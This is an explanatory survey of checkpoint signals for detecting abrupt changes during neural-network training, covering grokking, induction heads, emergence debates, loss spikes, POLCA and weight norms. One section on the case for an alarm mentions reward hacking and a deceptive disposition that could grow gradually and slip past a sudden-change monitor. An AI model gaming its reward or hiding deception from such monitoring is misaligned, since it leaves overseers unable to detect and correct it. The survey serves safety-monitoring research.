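# Signals for detecting abrupt changes across neural network training checkpoints

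## What a checkpoint monitor is meant to catch

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small steps. At each step, the training program feeds the network a batch of examples, computes its error, called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The Pythia models, a public family of language models that researchers often use to study training, went through 143,000 steps.

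During a training run, developers save copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint can be run like a finished model, so developers can test its behaviour, inspect its weights, or record its activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes between input and output. Checkpoint monitoring means computing a number, called a signal, at each checkpoint and tracking it over the run. An alarm is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding from the signal when to investigate or pause the run.

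A checkpoint monitor is meant to catch transitions, which are changes in a network's behaviour or internal structure that take a small part of the training run. Many papers call these "phase transitions", a term from physics, without implying a mathematical discontinuity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, uses the term in the same loose way and adds that behaviour and internals need not change at the same time or at the same speed.

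### Grokking and induction heads

The first of the two standard examples is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on half the entries of a table for division modulo 97 and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the test half barely rose before about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

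In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) took apart a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 to learn what happens before test loss drops. They found that the network places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation, using five "key frequencies", and they defined two measurements based on these frequencies. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, and excluded loss is the training loss when they are removed. The network memorised the training data up to epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The rotation circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, when restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose while ordinary training and test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, after most of the circuit had formed,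 as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers.

Induction heads form during ordinary language-model training. An attention head is a component that lets a transformer use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains "A B", the model becomes more likely to predict "B" when "A" appears again. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked these heads in 34 transformers and measured how much better each model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a gauge of how well it uses context. That advantage rose from under 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of the way through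 a large run. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, did not show the gain until the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer was enough. This makes it unlikely that the heads and the gain appeared together by coincidence, at least in small models.

The induction head is a better guide to a large training run than grokking. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from bulk text, uses most of its data only about once, so the model rarely trains for long after memorising it. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) therefore argues for adapting the definition of grokking. Something similar may still occur in pretraining. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) defined the delay by the model's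 exposure to particular phrases and found late generalisation in five grammatical phenomena. Nobody has shown that the numbers from modular arithmetic apply to pretraining.

### Abruptness depends on the ruler

Whether a change looks sudden depends partly on the score. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and the examiner gives credit only when every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p to the tenth power. Let p climb by about a tenth from each checkpoint to the next:

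| Checkpoint | Probability per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 34.9% |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong tokens falls almost linearly, but exact-match accuracy gains less than three points over the first two intervals and about eighty over the last two. On a 100-question test, the model would most likely score zero at checkpoints 1 and 2, which would make the later rise look even more abrupt.

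In real training runs, too, some measures of a change move later than others. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) tracks four measures of induction through one run, in which accuracy moved slightly later than the other three. Accuracy counts only first place, so it doesn't change while the correct token rises from 50,257th in the model's ranking to second. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) examines another small model, in which the behavioural scores for induction changed mostly within one stage of training. The measure of how strongly the two cooperating heads connect had been rising since about step 2,000, thousands of steps earlier.

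The time axis matters as much. In a million-step run, the rise that Power and colleagues saw fills only the last sixth of a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis it fills nine tenths and does not look sudden. The unit of training time can even change the direction of an effect. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, larger batches made induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens.

A monitor cannot resolve changes shorter than the gap between two checkpoints. The public OLMo models have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the first comes after 4 billion tokens of training, so Aoyama and colleagues judged that it probably postdates the induction transition. They used Pythia instead, which has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, which they list as a weakness of their evidence.

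### Are emergent abilities an artefact of the metric?

These points about measurement are central to a long dispute over emergent abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of score. The ten-token table above follows their model. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by the number of wrong digits instead of by exact match, the sudden gains with size became smooth. With larger test sets, they found that even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, over 92 per cent of the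 abilities that annotators had marked as emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

The argument works well against a jump on a benchmark, but it does not show that every jump disappears under a continuous score, and several groups have since looked for jumps that remain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them at intermediate checkpoints. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, all three models stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. The probability they gave to the correct option, which is a continuous score, had the same threshold. Because performance climbed gradually after the threshold and the checkpoints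 were 43 billion tokens apart, this is weak evidence for an abrupt change.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both camps. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a half-billion-parameter model in 80 random ways and retrained each version on a mixture with 10 per cent MMLU questions. The retrained models fell into two clusters, those that had picked up the multiple-choice format and those that had not. The split persisted when they measured loss instead of accuracy. On this account the jumps are real, but chance plays a large part in which runs have one, and the probability of success changes smoothly with model size. However, the experiment compares finished runs, so it doesn't show what happens inside a single run, which is what a monitor has to track.

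*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that a sudden jump in performance can reflect a change inside the network. They trained Pythia models of five sizes, each with ten random initialisations, and tracked the probability of the correct next token on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. In the runs they plotted, this probability stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The score was the probability itself, so the jump did not come from applying a threshold. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the missing performance, which ties the jump to an internal change. The tests used single prompts and models of at most 410 million parameters, and a jump between checkpoints 1,000 steps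 apart could have taken ten steps or nearly all 1,000.

Barez and colleagues also conclude that the choice of metric explains many reported jumps, but not all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives sensible checks to run before accepting a new jump as real: replacing exact match with a continuous score, separating easy items from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples, and looking for an internal measure that changes before the jump.

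### The case for an alarm, and the case against relying on one

Developers test for dangerous capabilities at intervals. If a capability can form within 1 per cent of a run, a model may pass one evaluation and acquire the capability well before the next, so a clean result at an intermediate checkpoint offers little assurance about the final model. Olsson and colleagues raised this worry in their study of induction heads. Their example was reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the measure it was trained to maximise. The same reasoning applies to goals, because training might change what a model pursues as well as what it can do. Evaluations also detect only what their designers thought to test, whereas a signal computed from weights or activations might register a reorganisation that nobody anticipated.

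The objection is that dangerous traits may not appear suddenly. A disposition to deceive could strengthen a little at every step, and a detector of sudden change would never flag it. Research on grokking supports this objection, since Nanda and colleagues found steady growth underneath the sudden improvement. Barez and colleagues also review controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually became induction-like, and the sharp transition came from their sum.

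Gradual change leaves more time to notice a harmful tendency, but this makes it less dangerous only if somebody is measuring that tendency. Ordinary evaluations should catch a slow-growing tendency that has a good behavioural test, but if no test exists, both the evaluations and the transition monitor will miss it. The monitor therefore helps cover the gaps between evaluations but does not replace them, and the absence of an alarm is not evidence of safety. How much of the total risk comes from sudden changes is unknown.

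### Noticing, explaining and predicting

Claims about monitoring often conflate detecting a change, identifying what changed, and predicting the change in advance. A kink in a curve can show that something changed without showing whether the model has learned to close brackets or to write malware. Explaining the kink requires further study of the model's behaviour or internals, as when Baherwani and colleagues traced a jump in probability to particular attention heads.

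Predicting when an abrupt change will happen is rarer. Aoyama and colleagues did so for induction heads with a formula that uses only the batch size B and the context size C (the length of text the model sees at once). The heads form after about e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62) updates. Predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. But the researchers fitted the formula to many runs in which they already knew what to look for. The formula also doesn't settle the timing of every related skill. Baherwani and colleagues found that the ability to continue a repeated sequence arrived at widely different times in runs that differed only in their random initialisation. For capabilities in general, Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when a transition would come.

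Retrospective detection finds a transition after the run, using the whole curve and often with the answer already known. Prospective detection raises an alarm during the run, using only past checkpoints. Many published successes are retrospective, and some have to be. Restricted loss, for instance, requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) dates the start of a breakthrough in a curve f to the time t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)], the point of greatest acceleration. Finding that maximum requires the complete curve, and the formula returns a date even for a run in which nothing sudden happened.

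The signals can be compared on five criteria. Overhead is the computation, storage and staff time a signal requires at each checkpoint. Sensitivity is the share of real transitions that trigger the alarm, which can be estimated only on runs where the transitions are already known. False alarms are those raised when no transition has occurred. At a rate of 1 per cent per checkpoint, a single signal followed over Pythia's 154 checkpoints would raise one or two per run. Lead time is the amount of training between an alarm and the moment the change shows in ordinary behavioural tests. In the modular-addition network, the circuit began to form 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped, but using that lead time would have required knowing which frequencies to watch. Interpretability is whether a person who receives the alarm can tell what it is about and decide whether to stop the run.

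## Watching the loss, in total and by example

The loss curve is the one signal that every run already logs. In a healthy run, each stretch of training lowers the loss by less than the stretch before, and a monitor can look for exceptions. Suppose the loss at evenly spaced checkpoints is 4.0, 3.6, 3.3 and 3.1. The drops shrink from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.2. If the next value is 2.7, the drop is back up to 0.4, and this stretch appears as a small bump on a plot.

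The decline in loss also normally slows abruptly early in training. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) calls this "loss deceleration" and reports it across model sizes and training setups. On logarithmic axes, the loss curve consists of straight segments that meet at the slowdown. An alarm for any change in slope would therefore go off early in almost every run.

Even an unusual bump is ambiguous, because three kinds of event can bend the curve:

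| Event | What the total loss usually does | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss spike | Jumps up, then often recovers within a few steps | Runaway values inside the network |
| Change of data or learning rate | Shifts or bends at a scheduled step | The log of changes to the run |
| Learning | Falls faster for a while, and the gain lasts | Which tokens improved |

### Loss spikes and their causes

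A loss spike is a sharp, temporary rise in the loss. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in *K2-V2* (2025), its report on a 70-billion-parameter model, scores each training step as follows:

z = (loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance between recent losses and the rolling median, and the factor 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard deviation. Recent losses are those from the last 1 per cent of the run, and any step with z above 5 counts as a spike. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team's report on six newer models, one step had a loss of 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89. The usual fluctuation was about 0.012, so z was about 15, yet training continued unharmed. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open OLMo 2 models, uses a similar score, the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations from the average of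 the last 1,000.

These scores work well for spikes but for little else. If a model learns a new skill over 1 per cent of the run, the rolling median falls along with the loss, so no single step stands out.

Most spikes are short. In the first phase of training K2-Horizon's largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, half of them lasted four steps or fewer. In a much worse spike, the loss climbed from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The K2 Team rolls training back to an earlier checkpoint only for long spikes, which it had seen damage performance on later tasks. Its automatic rule for this model requires ten consecutive losses above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. These thresholds are absolute, so someone has to reset them whenever the normal range of the loss shifts.

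Rollbacks also affect what later researchers can see. Of the 267 spikes in that first phase, 184 occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded, so the saved checkpoints come from a run with fewer spikes than the engineers saw. A replay also doesn't settle whether an event was a spike. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. When the team restarted from a checkpoint shortly before, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. Training passed this point reliably only after a restart from step 196,000.

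Some spikes start with the data. The OLMo 2 developers found many long runs of repeated text in the batches where spikes occurred. They removed documents in which a short sequence repeated 32 times or more, and spikes became rarer. However, the same text could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or in one ordering of the data but not in another. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found that skipping the batches that set off spikes only postponed them, so the weakness was in the weights or in the optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into weight updates.

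A common weakness is runaway growth in the network's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Attention logits determine how much weight each earlier token receives. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a trial run of a 53-billion-parameter model in which the largest attention logits soon exceeded 1,000, a level that usually leads to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence. The team's remedy, QK-Clip, checks each attention head after every update and shrinks the weights that produce its logits if the largest logit exceeds 100. Using QK-Clip, the team trained a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The team published the unsmoothed loss at every step, which is the right evidence for this claim because averaging can hide a spike four steps long.

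Output logits, which are converted into next-token probabilities, can also grow, and the damage may come very late. Chen and colleagues trained two 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens at different learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each update). The loss curves were almost identical for most of training, then the model with the higher rate deteriorated permanently. The researchers call this a "time-bomb" spike and trace it to rounding. In exact arithmetic, raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. But between 128 and 256, the 16-bit number format common in training can represent only whole numbers, so logits of 130.1 and 130.4 both become 130 and the difference between them is lost. In these experiments the rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before the loss rose, so it gave an earlier warning. Over the training lengths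 tested, the failure was prevented either by computing the output layer in 32-bit precision or by using a simpler optimiser for that layer.

Loss spikes also occur in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) links its spikes to extreme values in the expert layers and clamps those values to a fixed range. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a sharp spike as the experts' outputs grew, and settles on a penalty for large outputs. Its smaller models had not shown the instability, so a stable trial run at small scale does not guarantee a stable full run.

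Spikes can also come from the shape of the loss. If the loss curves too sharply in some direction, each update overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In plain gradient descent, this happens once the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a toy network that has two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. At a learning rate of 0.95, the limit is 2.11. When the weights start where the curvature is above the limit, they jump back and forth across the minimum, and the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The weights then settle where the curvature is 2.01. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that all seven spikes in a transformer of about 10 million parameters matched sustained periods above such a limit. It is still unknown whether the spikes in the largest runs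 have this cause.

Engineers often watch the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, for early warning. The OLMo 2 developers found that jumps in it often came before jumps in the loss. In *K2-Horizon*, a rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient norm over the last ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but rises 11 to 100 steps before the spike had no measurable effect. A rise within ten steps may be part of the spike itself. The gradient norm still helps with diagnosis, because a jump in the loss that comes with a surge in the norm is more likely to come from an optimisation failure than from a change in the text.

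### Changes of data and learning rate

The K2 Team stopped the 375-billion-parameter run after 210,000 steps, changed the mixture of training text, reset the optimiser and raised the learning rate again from near zero. The loss had averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps before the stop. It averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps after the restart, and was still 0.98 after 240,000 more steps. The higher loss doesn't show that the model got worse, because the losses before and after the restart were measured on different text.

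The learning rate can change the shape of the loss curve even when the training text stays the same. The OLMo 2 developers trained otherwise identical models at four learning rates. The higher rates gave a lower loss early on, but the lower rates eventually overtook them, in one comparison only after more than 200 billion tokens. Starting from each model at 300 billion tokens, the developers then reduced the learning rate to zero. All four models finished with practically the same loss, so those that had been behind caught up during the reduction. A steeper fall in loss while the learning rate is being reduced is therefore expected, and is not by itself evidence of a new ability.

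A dated log of every change to the run will explain most such bends. Measuring the loss on a fixed set of held-out text at each checkpoint removes the effect of changing data, but not that of the learning rate. Removing that effect requires comparing the run with others on the same schedule. *K2-Horizon* suggests that this is feasible. Four of its models, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and when the team divided each model's loss by its own final value, the four curves nearly coincided. A new run that departed from this common curve would be worth investigating. But the final loss isn't known during the run, so a live monitor would have to forecast it.

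### The bump that marked induction heads

The best-known case of real learning that shows in the total loss is the formation of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tracked it with an in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model that uses context well predicts later tokens better, so the score is negative. As the heads formed, its magnitude grew to about 0.4 nats. This means that the model on average gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, up from less than 1.2 times before the change. The bump in the total loss was small, but it was the only place in training where the curve became steeper.

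The researchers checked other possible explanations. Neither learning rate nor weight decay was scheduled to change during this period, and small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change. A one-layer model had no bump.

The score reacts so clearly because it is the difference in loss between two positions. Any improvement that lowers the loss equally at both cancels out, leaving only the benefit of the extra context. For the same reason, the score stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training even though predictions at the 50th token kept improving. Maintaining that gap as predictions improve may require new mechanisms, but the score would not detect them.

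The bump would be hard to find in a current run. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens falls within the first 0.04 per cent of Kimi K2's training, and the published loss plot leaves out the very beginning. K2-Horizon's largest model trained on about 34 million tokens per step, so the same window would run from about step 75 to step 150. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form, extrapolated to this much larger run, gives about step 100. The learning rate was still rising then and kept rising until step 4,500. The team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, so if either estimate is right, the transition was over before the first checkpoint.

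### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

Induction heads help with a great deal of text. Most skills affect far fewer tokens, and gains that arrive at different times can blur into a steady decline. Imagine a model that learns five skills, A to E. Each skill contributes 1 unit of loss before the model learns it and nothing afterwards. In between, its contribution follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(t − c)), where t is the checkpoint and c is the midpoint of the change. Let the midpoints fall at checkpoints 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20:

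| Checkpoint | A | B | C | D | E | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.22 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.77 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.23 |
| 11 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.77 |
| 13 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.23 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.77 |
| 17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 1.23 |
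| 19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The loss on skill C hardly changes up to checkpoint 9 and has nearly finished falling by 15, with almost half of the drop between checkpoints 11 and 13. The total loss, however, falls by about half a unit in every interval. Its slope still varies by about 14 per cent around the average, but adding one more skill midway between each neighbouring pair shrinks the variation to about 0.2 per cent. The smoothness of the total depends on how much neighbouring changes overlap. A hundred evenly spaced skills, each taking little more than 1 per cent of the run, would also give a nearly straight line. Even spacing favours a smooth total, though, and a cluster of skills learned together would still produce a bump.

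Noise makes small gains even harder to see. Suppose a new skill lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000. The total loss then falls by 0.0002, a sixtieth of the usual step-to-step fluctuation in the K2-Horizon example above. Averaging the noise down to that level would take about 3,600 steps. Late in that run, ordinary progress over the same number of steps lowered the loss by about 0.0006, three times as much as the new skill would.

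### Following the loss on single tokens

The obvious remedy is to look at the loss on individual tokens instead of the average. Olsson and colleagues did this for the opening of *Harry Potter*, comparing the loss before and after induction heads formed. The loss fell sharply on the last token of "Dursleys", a name that the passage repeats. It rose on "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now predicted it again. These two changes identify the new behaviour far better than the bump in the average loss does. They also show that a gain in ability can raise the loss on some text.

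The researchers recorded the loss on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, at every checkpoint. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation, to plot each run as a path in two dimensions. The path turned sharply while induction heads were forming. If each text is 512 tokens long, the measurement covers about 5 million tokens per checkpoint, less than a sixth of what K2-Horizon's largest model processed in a single training step. Recording per-token losses takes so little computation that it is easy to add to any run.

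It works less well when one token depends on several skills. To predict a digit in a sum, for example, a model must know which column it is working on and whether to carry a one. If it learns these at different times, the token's loss reflects both.

### POLCA: splitting the loss by direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues developed Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA) for this problem. It splits each token's loss according to the direction in which the weights moved. A direction is a particular combination of changes to all the weights.

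The method first builds a set of directions, called a basis. At regular intervals during training, the researchers find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. This is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. They remove any overlap with the directions already chosen and add the result to the set. In the sharpest directions, the weights often swing back and forth without lasting progress, so the researchers later drop every direction along which the average loss rose over the run.

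Next, POLCA estimates how much each direction contributed to the change in a token's loss between two neighbouring checkpoints:

contribution ≈ slope × distance + ½ × curvature × distance²

The slope and curvature describe the token's loss along that direction, and the distance is how far the weights moved along it. With a slope of −2, a distance of 0.1 and a curvature of 4, the contribution is −0.2 + 0.02 = −0.18. Adding up the contributions from the start of training gives a separate loss curve for every token in every direction. Two skills that the plain loss combines can then appear as drops in two different curves, if the weights moved in different directions as the model learned them.

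For each direction, a clustering algorithm (HDBSCAN) then groups tokens with similarly shaped curves and sets aside the rest. The assumption is that tokens whose loss falls at the same time and in the same direction depend on the same skill.

Finally, the researchers date each breakthrough with the greatest-acceleration formula, which compares the change just after each moment with the change just before it. On a rising curve such as accuracy, the formula's maximum marks the start of the breakthrough, but on a falling loss it marks the point where the drop levels off. For skill C in the table above, with a spacing of two checkpoints, the formula gives checkpoint 13. Reversing the sign gives checkpoint 11, where the steepest part of the drop starts.

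The main test used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that adds two three-digit numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues tracked 5,000 output digits every 20 steps for 10,000 steps and built a basis of 50 directions. Clustering the plain loss curves separated the digits largely by position (thousands, hundreds, tens and units), because the model learned the positions at clearly different times. It did not separate the digits that involve a carry from those that don't. Digits with a carry made up 51 per cent of the best cluster, which is little better than chance if the digits of the problems are random, because almost half of the tens and hundreds digits would then involve a carry.

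With POLCA, the best cluster was 97 per cent carries and contained 74 per cent of all the carries that the algorithm had assigned to a group. POLCA also found breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the total loss had levelled off, in 35.5 per cent of its clusters, while clustering the plain loss found no clusters with breakthroughs that late.

POLCA's advantage may come partly from having more chances to find a good cluster. The researchers knew which digits involved carries and reported the best cluster across all of POLCA's many directions, whereas the plain loss has only one set of curves. In their control experiments, fifty random directions also produced a cluster that was 90 per cent carries, so much of the gain on carrying comes from splitting the loss, whichever directions are used. But only 3 per cent of the random-direction clusters had a late breakthrough, so finding late changes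 does seem to depend on directions of high curvature.

In the second experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. They kept 26 of 30 directions, and 22 of these had at least one cluster that a simple grammatical label could describe. In one cluster, the model had learned to predict "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Its loss moved in the opposite direction from the loss of a cluster of similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Some of these curves dropped suddenly while the plain loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. Clustering the plain loss revealed breakthroughs only very early in training.

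The language result is weaker evidence than the arithmetic one. In arithmetic the researchers could check every digit for a carry, but Wikipedia text has no such ground truth. They refined the labels by hand after looking at typical examples, and labels based on parts of speech can't describe a skill such as recalling facts or following an argument. Still, a person can read the tokens in a POLCA cluster, which makes it a much better starting point than a kink in the total loss.

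Kangaslahti and colleagues name two practical obstacles to using POLCA in a large run: the Hessian directions take a lot of computation, and checkpoints must be saved often. The final weights of K2-Horizon's largest model take up 758 gigabytes, so saving 500 checkpoints, as many as the arithmetic experiment used, would need about 380 terabytes. Each direction contains one number for every weight, so a basis of 50 directions is as large as 50 copies of the model. They suggest that directions requiring less computation might work, but the random ones in their test missed nearly all the late breakthroughs.

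POLCA as published is also retrospective. It draws its directions from the whole run, discards some of them based on how the run ended, and clusters complete curves. A live version could use only past checkpoints, and it might miss a skill that the model learned by moving in a new direction until that direction was added to the basis. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not test a live version, so its lead time and false alarm rate are unknown.

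## Watching the size of the weights

Anyone with a checkpoint can compute the size of its weights without running the model, so the result, unlike the loss, doesn't depend on a choice of text. The usual measure is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. The same formula applied to a single weight matrix gives that layer's norm, and the squared layer norms add up to the squared norm of the whole network.

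Computing the norm of the weights takes less compute than training on one token. Squaring each weight and adding up the results takes two operations per weight. Training a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, takes roughly six operations per weight for each token.

### What moves the norm

AdamW, a widely used optimiser, changes every weight in two ways at each step. In a simplified version of the formula in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025),

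new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × u

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and u is the recent average gradient divided by its typical size. The first term shrinks every weight by the same small fraction. The second usually makes the norm larger, because a step at right angles to the current weights always takes them further from zero.

Weight decay removes more at each step as the norm grows, so it eventually cancels the growth caused by gradient updates, as *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) explains. If every gradient update were at right angles to the weights, the norm would settle near U × √(η/2λ), where U is the overall size of u. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) makes the same assumption and warns that real updates violate it, though norms often stabilise near the predicted value. Under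 this formula, a higher learning rate raises the norm and a higher weight decay lowers it, whatever the model is learning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) shows the learning rate's effect in a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, where the norms of the attention matrices rose while the learning rate was warming up and fell as it came down.

Weight decay shrinks weights slowly. Without the gradient term, the weights would shrink to about 37 per cent of their size in 1/(ηλ) steps. With a learning rate η of 0.0003 and a weight decay λ of 0.1, which *Straight to Zero* (2025) calls typical for language models, that is about 33,000 steps. In 1,000 steps, the usual gap between Pythia's checkpoints, the weights would shrink by only 3 per cent. Wang and Aitchison, in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024), point out that AdamW's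 weights are a moving average of past updates, and that 1/(ηλ) is roughly the number of steps the average covers.

An event may therefore change the norm only after a long delay. If some of a model's weights become unnecessary, weight decay takes tens of thousands of steps to remove them, and ten times as long once the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak. Gradient updates can change the norm much faster, as they do in some loss spikes.

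### The case from grokking

Interest in the weight norm as a signal comes mainly from grokking. In the modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered, the sum of squared weights fell smoothly while the rotation circuit formed, then sharply during the cleanup phase, when test loss dropped. Their explanation is that the finished circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours the circuit. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions).

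Someone who knew nothing about the key frequencies could have tracked the weight norm during the run, but not restricted loss. The norm began to fall thousands of epochs before test loss did. However, weight decay would also shrink the weights of a network that had memorised its data and had nothing more to learn, so the fall alone would not have justified predicting a drop in test loss.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) tested whether the norm causes the delay. They argue that networks can fit the training data at many large norms, but that the solutions that generalise lie near one moderate norm, w_c. A network that starts at a larger norm, w₀, memorises quickly but generalises only after weight decay has shrunk its norm to near w_c. This takes about ln(w₀/w_c) times the decay timescale. For a network that starts at twice w_c, that is about 700 steps at Nanda and colleagues'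 settings (a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1) and about 23,000 steps at the language-model settings above.

The researchers then produced grokking in tasks where it doesn't normally occur. They trained an image classifier on 1,000 handwritten digits instead of 60,000 and enlarged its initial weights, and its test accuracy rose long after it had fitted the training set. A film-review classifier with initial weights six times the usual size fitted its training data within about 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000. The researchers also removed grokking from a modular-addition transformer by starting it at 0.8 times its usual norm and holding the norm there, which made training and test accuracy rise almost together.

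These interventions are much stronger evidence than a norm that happens to fall at the right time. The last one also shows that the norm can miss a change, since it stayed constant while the network learned to generalise.

Later work looked for a norm at which grokking happens. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found similar norms in five networks of the same width, with a spread of about 15 per cent. The activation function affected how quickly a network reached that norm but hardly changed the norm itself. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 runs with a clear delay between the two. It conjectures that generalisation comes when the norm has fallen to between 0.3 and 0.5 of its value at memorisation. The speed of the fall predicted when a run would grok, but the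 norm at memorisation did not.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the idea of a threshold directly. They first let a small network learn addition modulo 59 and recorded its norm when test accuracy reached 90 per cent. They then repeated the run, but after memorisation they rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value:

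| Held norm, relative to the free run | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
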